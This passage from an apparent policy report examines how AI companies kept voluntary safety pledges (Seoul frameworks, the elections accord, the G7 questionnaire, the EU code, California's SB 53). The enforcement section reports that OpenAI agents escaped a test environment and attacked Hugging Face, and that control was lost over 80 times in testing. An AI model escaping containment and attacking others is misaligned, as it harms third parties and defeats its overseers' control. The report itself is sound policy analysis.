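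The scores describe what companies wrote, which can be better or worse than what they do. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Frameworks are meant to produce this kind of action, and Google DeepMind took it even though its depth score was only 20%. However, the account of these steps comes from the companies themselves.

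The scores are also out of date for some companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. A new assessment could change the order of the top companies, because companies have added detail to some parts of their frameworks and weakened others, including promises to pause.

Some promises depend on what competitors do. In its framework, as revised for the Paris summit, Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and warned that it might not adopt its protocols unless others adopted similar ones. In Barrett's model of treaties, this sort of threat holds a coalition together, but only if the other members want to keep it going. With eight signatories lacking a framework, the same condition could become a reason to do less. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that if companies measure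 a model's risk against rival models already on the market, standards could fall everywhere without any company appearing to lower its own.

### How much the missing frameworks affect the measures

How equal the depth scores look depends mostly on whether a researcher includes the eight signatories without a framework. The figures below are calculated from the study's scores, and the last column counts each of the eight as zero.

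| Measure | Twelve companies with a framework | All twenty signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 19% | 11% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Top-two share | 29% | 29% |
| Effective number of contributors | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The Gini coefficient more than doubles. When a group gains members who score zero, the new coefficient follows from the old one:

G for all signatories = share with a framework × G among them + share without one

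For Seoul, the measured inequality is 0.6 × 0.226 + 0.4, or about 0.54. Companies that published no framework account for 0.40 of this, or about three-quarters, and differences among the rest account for 0.14.

The Gini coefficient for all twenty signatories is the better measure of how evenly they have delivered on the pledge, because the lower figure, for twelve, leaves out the companies that did least. The figure for twelve is better for showing how much the frameworks differ. But the figure for twenty treats IBM and Samsung as if they had done nothing. If each received 8%, the same as Cohere, the coefficient would be 0.48. It would fall further if some of the six remaining companies had no frontier model and therefore, arguably, nothing to publish.

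Both figures also depend on treating a score as an amount of work. No company came close to the 100% maximum, so the cap does not hide the leaders' efforts the way it does with the White House indicators. But a framework that scores 34% did not necessarily take twice as much work as one that scores 17%, and much of a company's safety spending does not appear in its framework.

### The Chinese signatories

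Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said at the time that it was imperative to prioritise "robust safety measures". Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three has published a framework, and adds that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies.

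Five of the seventeen other signatories (29%) also have no framework. If nationality made no difference, three signatories picked at random would all lack a framework about 5% of the time. This suggests that nationality may matter, but three companies are a very small sample, and two of them signed only days before the deadline. Of the United Arab Emirates' two signatories, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

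In December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, the China AI Industry Alliance issued an AI Safety Commitment for Chinese companies. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the commitment focuses on compliance, transparency and controllability in developing and using AI, and calls on companies to take the main responsibility for safety. These aims are much broader than the Seoul promise to publish thresholds and a plan for what happens when a model crosses them.

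A company could act on the Chinese commitment, or report to its own government, without appearing in METR's count. A missing framework is therefore weak evidence about how much safety work a Chinese developer does, but strong evidence that the developer has not kept its Seoul promise. Publication was the point of that promise, because other governments and rival companies can't rely on precautions they can't see.

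Signing the Seoul commitments is not a reliable guide to a company's safety practice in any region. Of the three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI and Mistral AI signed and DeepSeek did not.

### Failure or diffusion

Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, so at most five of the twelve frameworks METR counts can predate 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024, making it one of the early ones, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

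An optimistic reading is that this is the normal spread of a new practice. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic tried it first, and other companies copied it once they could see what a framework looked like. Later frameworks would then be thin because they are first attempts, while the early companies have had time to revise theirs. The scores give this some support, since the three companies that had policies before Seoul average 29% and the nine that followed average 16%. But G42 and Meta, which both started later, scored higher than Google DeepMind.

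The number of companies with published frameworks reached twelve within weeks of the Paris summit and did not change for the rest of the year. This fits less well with the idea of a spreading practice, which should have kept gaining adopters, especially with twelve examples to copy and templates from METR. Companies seem to have responded to a deadline. Those that missed it had little reason to hurry, because nobody set another one and the penalty was a bad grade from a watchdog.

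Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all released their first frameworks within the same few days, by the deadline they had agreed to nine months before. They might have published them eventually without the pledge, but it is unlikely that all three would have chosen that week. The timing is some of the better evidence that an AI pledge changed what companies published.

The frameworks' value depends partly on what happens to them after publication, and those that started thin have not consistently become stronger. The Future of Life Institute found fuller documents at five leading companies in 2026. However, Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's index also found key commitments weakened.

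Even a thin framework might matter in court. Wildeford points out that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with others in its industry. Once most developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, one that doesn't is easier to sue. For this purpose, twelve modest frameworks could be more useful than three good ones, because they show that the practice is common. But modest frameworks could also set a low standard, since a developer might defend itself by showing that its precautions were no worse than those its competitors had published.

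Wildeford also expects voluntary practices to give lawmakers something proven to build on, as early airline safety standards did for aviation rules. That has begun to happen with frameworks, which California's SB 53 and the EU's code now require from some developers. If Mistral AI or another of the remaining signatories publishes a framework in the next year or two, it may do so more because of the law than because of its promise at Seoul.

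## The 2024 AI Elections Accord and the G7 reporting framework

The AI Elections Accord had a list of signatories but never required them to report. Organisations take part in the G7's Hiroshima framework by answering a standard questionnaire, but nobody keeps a list of the companies that ought to answer it. Comparing the two shows how much a common set of questions improves disclosure over letting each company choose what to send.

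### What the elections accord covered

Technology companies announced the accord in Munich in February 2024, at the start of a year in which more than 40 countries would hold elections. In the text that the Munich Security Conference published, they committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-generated images or certifies where content came from, such as watermarks.
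2. Assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content.
3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Seek to respond appropriately to what they detect, while respecting free expression.
5. Share good practice with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups and academics.
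8. Support public awareness, for example through education campaigns.

The accord covered audio, video and images that faked candidates or officials, or that misled people about how to vote. It did not cover text, although researchers had found in January 2024 that five leading chatbots regularly gave wrong answers to questions about voting, according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). It also left out products sold mainly to businesses.

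Much of the accord's wording is loose. Prevention is the first of its goals, but none of its eight steps commits companies to stopping a model from producing a fake video of a candidate. A company could arguably complete the sixth step by publishing one policy, and it had no deadline for reporting on anything.

Six of the seven companies that joined the original 20 had done so by mid-May, according to CyberScoop. LinkedIn and GitHub signed separately from their owner, Microsoft, so the 27 signatories represent at most 25 independent businesses. Critics were already asking for evidence that the companies had acted. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center and the scholar David Evan Harris wanted monthly public reports. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft was confident that the companies would meet their commitments and suggested judging them when the election arrived.

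### Three chances to report

Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024 to ask what they had done. In September, they were invited to submit progress updates for publication on the accord's website, and in December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 companies. Although 85% of the signatories gave Warner some information, fewer than half submitted an update, and only 12 answered the Center. The six that responded all three times were ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

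Three of the accord's six signatories from the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic and Meta) skipped at least one request, while ElevenLabs, a start-up that makes synthetic voices, answered them all. The Forum members still did better as a group, since three of the six answered every request, compared with only three of the other 21 signatories.

More companies answered Warner than anyone else, which may be because a senator can propose legislation. He also asked first, so some companies may have felt by December that they had already replied. Google told the Center that its update on the accord's website was still its latest.

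Companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. The average was higher in the replies to Warner, at 75%, even though he let companies answer in any form. These averages must exclude missing reports, because companies sent fewer than 60% of the reports they could have sent. Counting each missing report as zero would lower the overall average to about 40%.

### How the Brennan Center rated the replies

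For each of the three requests, the Brennan Center rated every commitment for every company as met, partly met, not met or not reported, or not applicable. To count as met, a commitment needed specific actions that matched most of the accord's examples. The Center read the replies more strictly where the accord used firm language than where it only suggested what a company might do.

The category "not applicable" covered duties that did not fit a company's products, such as content policies at ARM. It also covered companies that had no real opportunity to reply. Warner's office never wrote to Zefr, and True Media was closing down when the Center's deadline arrived.

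The Center then combined the three sets of ratings by taking each company's highest rating on each commitment. This favours companies that replied more often. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the Center gave it a partial rating for public education. In its reply to Warner, Google described election information panels, a €25 million investment in media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and the Center rated the same commitment as met.

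Few replies contained that much detail. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on several commitments, but every company had a substantial share of partial ratings. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe any specific measures. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but did not describe any contribution to it. Anthropic gave Warner information on seven commitments but not on the eighth, public education, so it received "not met" on that one.

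Companies' emails to the Center show how little a response could contain. Amazon (2025) replied twelve days after the deadline, having explained that staff absences had delayed it. It described its red-teaming, security and image watermarks but did not mention elections. Arm sent a single paragraph about tracing the origin of digital content. ElevenLabs answered within hours by pointing to an update it had published in October, so a company could complete the set of three responses with a few sentences. The Center had asked companies to address each numbered commitment, which Google did for its White House commitments but not for the elections accord.

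The Center accepted the companies' own accounts of their work, so its ratings are better evidence of which companies explained their actions than of which ones acted. The Center also notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. That does not show that the accord worked, because nobody knows how much deceptive content there would have been without it.

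### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit in Japan. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as assessing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The OECD designed a questionnaire to monitor how organisations apply the code, tested it in the summer of 2024 and opened it in February 2025.

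Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first 24 reports for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about AI systems
- governance and the handling of incidents
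- marking AI-generated content
- safety research and investment
- benefits to society

Most of the questions were open-ended, and organisations could write as much or as little as they liked.

Anyone who develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if their country meets the OECD's conditions. The first participants therefore included a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies, as well as OpenAI and Google.

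The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in May 2026, with a simpler structure aimed partly at small businesses. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents.

### Who reported in 2025 and 2026

The OECD lists 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 published in 2026 up to the end of November. The table below, calculated from that list, breaks them down by country. Its last row counts reports from the twelve developers whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed. The 2026 figures include Google, which probably reported again.

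| Reports from | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 9 | 10 |
| The twelve developers with safety frameworks | 5 | 5 |

The total rose by 40%, but the number of leading developers reporting did not rise. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2025. Cohere joined in 2026, but Amazon did not file a second report. Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia and Mistral AI have not reported in either year.

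Not every absent organisation chose to stay out. Organisations from the United Arab Emirates were not eligible when Bogen and colleagues wrote, which ruled out G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both signatories of the Seoul commitments. Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that had served on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire answered it in the first round, so lack of awareness cannot explain every absence either.

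France accounts for the whole increase. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency, and many of the organisations that promised in advance to use it were French. Japan, which had started the process during its own presidency, supplied the most reports in the first round. Recruitment by the host country fits the figures better than the simpler form does. The simpler form may have helped small French companies take part, but if it had been the main cause, reports should also have increased elsewhere.

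Deadlines also affected when organisations reported. Nineteen of the 25 reports in 2025 appeared by the end of April, around a mid-April deadline. In 2026, organisations had until 1 September to have their reports included in the OECD's next analysis, and the OECD published 31 of the 35 reports together on 2 October. Similarly, most of the new frameworks promised at Seoul appeared just before the Paris summit.

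The thirteen companies that Digital Policy Alert named at the launch all kept their promise to report. Twelve of the reports came out in April 2025, and Amazon's followed at the end of October. More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0 of the framework, but only about 20 had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not. The pledge set no deadline, so they could still keep it.

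### How much the reports reveal

The first-round reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Length is a poor guide to what a report contains, but by that measure the work was spread fairly evenly across the 24 reports, with a Gini coefficient of 0.28. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. The Korean school's report was 14 pages. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

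A report can be short because it refers readers to other documents. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links, and some used them in place of an answer. Linking saves large developers from repeating what they have already published, but a linked page can change or disappear, and anyone comparing companies has to gather the answers from several places. Smaller organisations tended to write their answers out. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the closest public scrutiny may give less detail because they prefer to manage their disclosures through their own publications.

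The questions also encouraged general answers. Many had the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could mention a privacy policy without explaining what it did to keep personal details out of its training data. Reports described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most did not clearly separate measures in place from those planned or on trial.

Organisations answering the same question could be describing different things. Thirteen of the 24 wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed that with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the others took a mixture of approaches. A reader comparing how two companies test a model before release may find that only one of them has written about a particular model.

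Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. The study criticizes the large developers' answers, which suggests that these connections did not make it especially lenient.

### Who checks the answers

Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

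As a sanction, the OECD can remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report, or letting more than a year pass without a new one. The first two problems are unlikely to be discovered often without an inspection, but checking for the third requires only the dates of the reports. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had gone more than a year since their last published report.

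### What a common template changes

The questionnaire has not made it easy to see which organisations have not reported. It has no list of expected participants, so Meta's absence looks the same as that of a company that has never heard of the scheme. A missing report was noticeable only when an organisation had promised to file one or had filed one the year before. A pledge that combined the accord's named signatories with the questionnaire's set questions would show who had not replied and which questions the others had avoided.

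The template makes gaps within a report easier to find. Anthropic could leave public education out of its letter to Warner without comment, whereas the OECD's rules require an answer to every question. An organisation can still write "not applicable" or answer vaguely.

A list of questions also makes it harder for a company to discuss only the risks it prefers. Saeri and colleagues examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies published about AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies, so the figures may not hold for the developers that write most about misalignment. The Hiroshima questionnaire would only partly correct this imbalance, because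 its questions cover how an organisation identifies risks but let the organisation choose which ones to name.

According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participating companies do not want the template to become a ranking because they think scores would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. The concern is fair while nobody verifies the answers, since a company that admitted a weakness would score below one that hid it. But without comparison, a company with better practices gains little from reporting them. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their shortcomings.

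Some participants told the OECD that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is plausible for a company that had never written its procedures down, but it is again the companies' own account. Stronger evidence that reporting changes behaviour comes from a compulsory scheme, and there is no comparable result for the voluntary questionnaire. Listed companies in the United Kingdom cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers when they were required to include their emissions in annual reports, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite.

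The G7 reporting framework may eventually let researchers track changes within the same company, since fifteen organisations, and probably Google as well, have now reported in both years. Researchers will have to allow for the new questions in version 2.0, and for first reports that often did not separate current practices from plans.

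## The EU code of practice, the EU AI Pact and California's SB 53

A company that ignored its Seoul promise risked little more than a bad grade from a watchdog. In the European Union and California, similar promises are now backed by law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, who can follow a voluntary code as one way to meet them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state fine those that break them. Both laws also apply to companies that never signed a pledge, so they give some evidence on whether companies that did little voluntarily do more when required to.

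### How the EU code works

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every developer of such a model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, must also test the models and protect them from cyberattack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These extra duties also apply to models released under an open-source licence.

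Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no binding obligations of its own. Developers that sign the code can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following it, while others have to show this some other way. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

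A company that refuses to sign the code therefore still has the same duties, but it gives up the easier way of proving that it complies. In Barrett's model, by contrast, a country that stays out of a treaty doesn't have to do the work.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is the most demanding. It requires signatories to reduce the risks of their models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of how to do this, such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training a model to refuse some requests and giving vetted users access first. Signatories must also decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. They must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

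That is more than most companies promised about governance in their Seoul frameworks, but the commitment's meaning is not settled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, is a legal analysis of how companies should interpret this one commitment.

### Who has signed, and who has costly duties

The Commission's list of 9 September 2026 contains 21 full signatories and xAI. The table groups them by whether they have published a safety framework for severe risks.

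| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework (7) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (safety chapter only) |
| Seoul signatory without a full framework (2) | IBM, Mistral AI |
| Other signatories (13) | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

The Commission says only that the safety chapter applies to a "small number" of providers. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but developers often keep that figure secret, so outsiders can't count the companies exactly. The most likely candidates are xAI and the five signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Including Cohere and Mistral AI, which also develop large general-purpose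 models, would bring the total from six to eight. The most expensive duties therefore fall on an estimated six to eight of the 22 companies (27% to 36%).

The other signatories may still be meeting their commitments. A company that makes only small models can keep every promise that applies to it by documenting those models and respecting copyright.

Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission, however, claims that signing gives companies more certainty. Both could be right, because signing makes the method of compliance clearer but also ties a company to specific practices that it might otherwise argue the Act does not require.

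xAI accepted the safety chapter, but complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. It must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A company that wanted to avoid costly safety work would hardly choose to sign only this chapter. On the other hand, the AI Act would have required much of that work from xAI anyway, so its signature says little about how much it was willing to do voluntarily.

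### The AI Pact

The Commission designed the AI Pact, a much broader set of pledges, to prepare companies for the AI Act before its duties applied. Some 700 companies had shown interest by September 2024, Kroet reported, but just over a hundred signed at first. They included multinationals and small firms in telecoms, healthcare, banking, car-making and aeronautics, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). Meta was absent at the launch. In July 2026 the Commission put the total at more than 230, ten times the number that had signed the code but only a third of those that had shown interest.

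Pingen (2024), in *Over 100 Companies Commit to EU AI Pact*, lists three core promises:

- adopt a strategy for complying with the Act
- identify AI systems that the Act is likely to treat as high-risk
- teach staff about AI

More than half of the first signatories added other pledges, such as ensuring human oversight.

The depth of these promises depends on how long companies made them before the law required the same work. Teaching staff about AI became a legal duty in February 2025, less than five months after the first companies signed. The promise to identify high-risk systems could prove deeper than intended, because the EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A company that listed its high-risk systems in 2024 did so at least three years before those rules apply.

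Nobody appears to have counted how many of these pledges the companies kept. The Commission says on its page that they reached "multiple milestones" and links to a video of testimonies. The growth from 100 to 230 signatories shows that more companies signed, but not what share of their pledges they kept.

### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

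SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only those that also had more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must publish a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably all qualify. Unlike the EU's code, which Meta can refuse to sign, SB 53 is mandatory.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, lists four grounds for a fine under SB 53: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a statement that breaks the law, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The fine depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it.

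According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and protected false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public if they gave the state confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill.

The maximum fine is small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue promises to assess every major model for a certain risk, releases five models in a year and assesses none of them. If each release counts as one violation, the developer faces fines of up to $5 million, or about two hours' revenue. The fine would deter such a company only if it committed many violations or if the bad publicity mattered more than the money.

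The definition of a large developer may change. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to a state Senate analysis.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million. Companies have until 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

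The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office sent one set to a group that included some of the most advanced developers, asking about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

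In October the Commission was still reviewing replies to its requests, including some from Chinese companies, and had not named any recipient. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law. As of early December, there was no public record of a fine.

In the first prominent accusation under California's SB 53, the watchdog The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6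 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But The Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control. The allegation looks fairly strong on that point if the law requires OpenAI to publish the tiers, but no court has yet decided whether it does. Stelling and colleagues had warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

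In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, loss of control over a model is reportable when it causes death or injury. The amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that resulted in harm. In August, OpenAI called for the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained and tested, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

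California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisances, but not SB 53.

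The lawsuit still bears on safety promises because California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. If the court agrees, a company could be liable for breaking its public assurances even where no AI law requires it to make them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. That could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

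The investigation has already produced information that voluntary reporting might not have. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of withholding details despite a subpoena.

### Whether law lifts the laggards

California's legislature expected SB 53 to make reporting more even across developers. It acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces these findings.

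However, SB 53 probably applies to few of the eight Seoul signatories without a full framework. IBM and Samsung easily pass the revenue threshold but are not known for training models of the required size, and start-ups such as Inflection AI probably have too little revenue. The law mostly binds companies that had published a framework before it existed, so it is better suited to making those companies keep their promises than to getting others to contribute.

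The AI Act also covers smaller companies because it has no revenue threshold. The AI Office sent its second set of requests to companies that had ignored both a duty and an invitation to talk. If many of them now publish training-data summaries, that would be good evidence that enforcement gets lagging companies to comply. It would not show that they had become more careful about severe risks, since most of them may have no safety duties under the Act.

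So far, neither law has visibly increased the number of companies with public frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public framework version available in September 2026 and found that they came from twelve developers, the same number METR had counted eighteen months earlier. This count could miss some progress, because the EU's code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full.

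xAI may be a company that the law moved, since it published its overdue final framework in August 2025, the month when the AI Act's duties began. Public criticism could equally explain the timing, and the final version was weaker than the draft. Even if the law produced the document, it did not produce a stronger one.

Enforcement may also lead some small developers to stop offering their models in Europe. The AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it could reach 30% of turnover for a company that earns €50 million a year. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum on a small developer, but the risk could be enough to make some leave. Their departure would raise companies' average record without any of them doing more.

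### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising little. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, pointed out to Forlini and Nolan that each company writes its own rules and then only has to keep them. A developer that writes that it "may consider" pausing doesn't break its framework by not pausing. The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but a company can cover them in general terms.

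Zhu found that commitments have been getting weaker. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and 75% of the changes weakened or removed one. Under a strict standard, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings in their own accounts of the revision, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The exact figures deserve some caution. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually, and no one else coded the changes independently. He also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the share of weakenings.

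More importantly, the study doesn't test whether the law caused the weakening. xAI dropped its thresholds after the AI Act's duties began but before California's governor signed SB 53. Companies could also have weakened their commitments because of competition, because a promise proved impractical, or because their newest model would breach it. A better test would compare revisions before and after each law took effect, and include developers that the law doesn't cover. Only seven developers have published more than one labelled version, so the result would be imprecise.

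A fine of $1 million is too small to explain why a company would rewrite its safety policy, but a lawsuit that threatens its profits might explain it. If California wins its case against OpenAI, other developers will have a stronger reason to remove precise assurances from their public documents and to honor the ones that remain.

Some developers have responded by writing separate legal and voluntary documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. This could let a company be ambitious in its voluntary policy while limiting what a regulator can hold it to, but it could also make the voluntary policy easier to abandon. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, so readers can see the company's list of changes but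 can't check it against the old texts.

OpenAI's legal document does not fit the claim that liability makes promises vaguer. It is more specific than the voluntary framework on loss of control, which it gives its own category and three tiers. That precision also allowed The Midas Project to notice that the tiers were missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. Outsiders therefore depend on promises specific enough to check from public documents.

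If California fines OpenAI over the missing tiers, other developers may promise less in response, but if it does nothing, developers will be able to break precise promises without penalty. The EU's approach partly avoids this problem because the code sets out what a framework must contain, so a signatory can't escape a duty by leaving it out. California could likewise set a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the important decisions for the law's first years.

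SB 53 already requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu proposes that the company should also have to list each change, so that it could still weaken a promise but would have to tell readers which one.

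## The Frontier Model Forum and the supply of shared safety research

A company can score at most 30 points on the White House indicators, but there is no such limit on the research, money and warnings about threats it can contribute. These contributions therefore better show how unequal the work can become. Companies share some of them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose six members scored highest on the indicators.

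### Who can join the Forum

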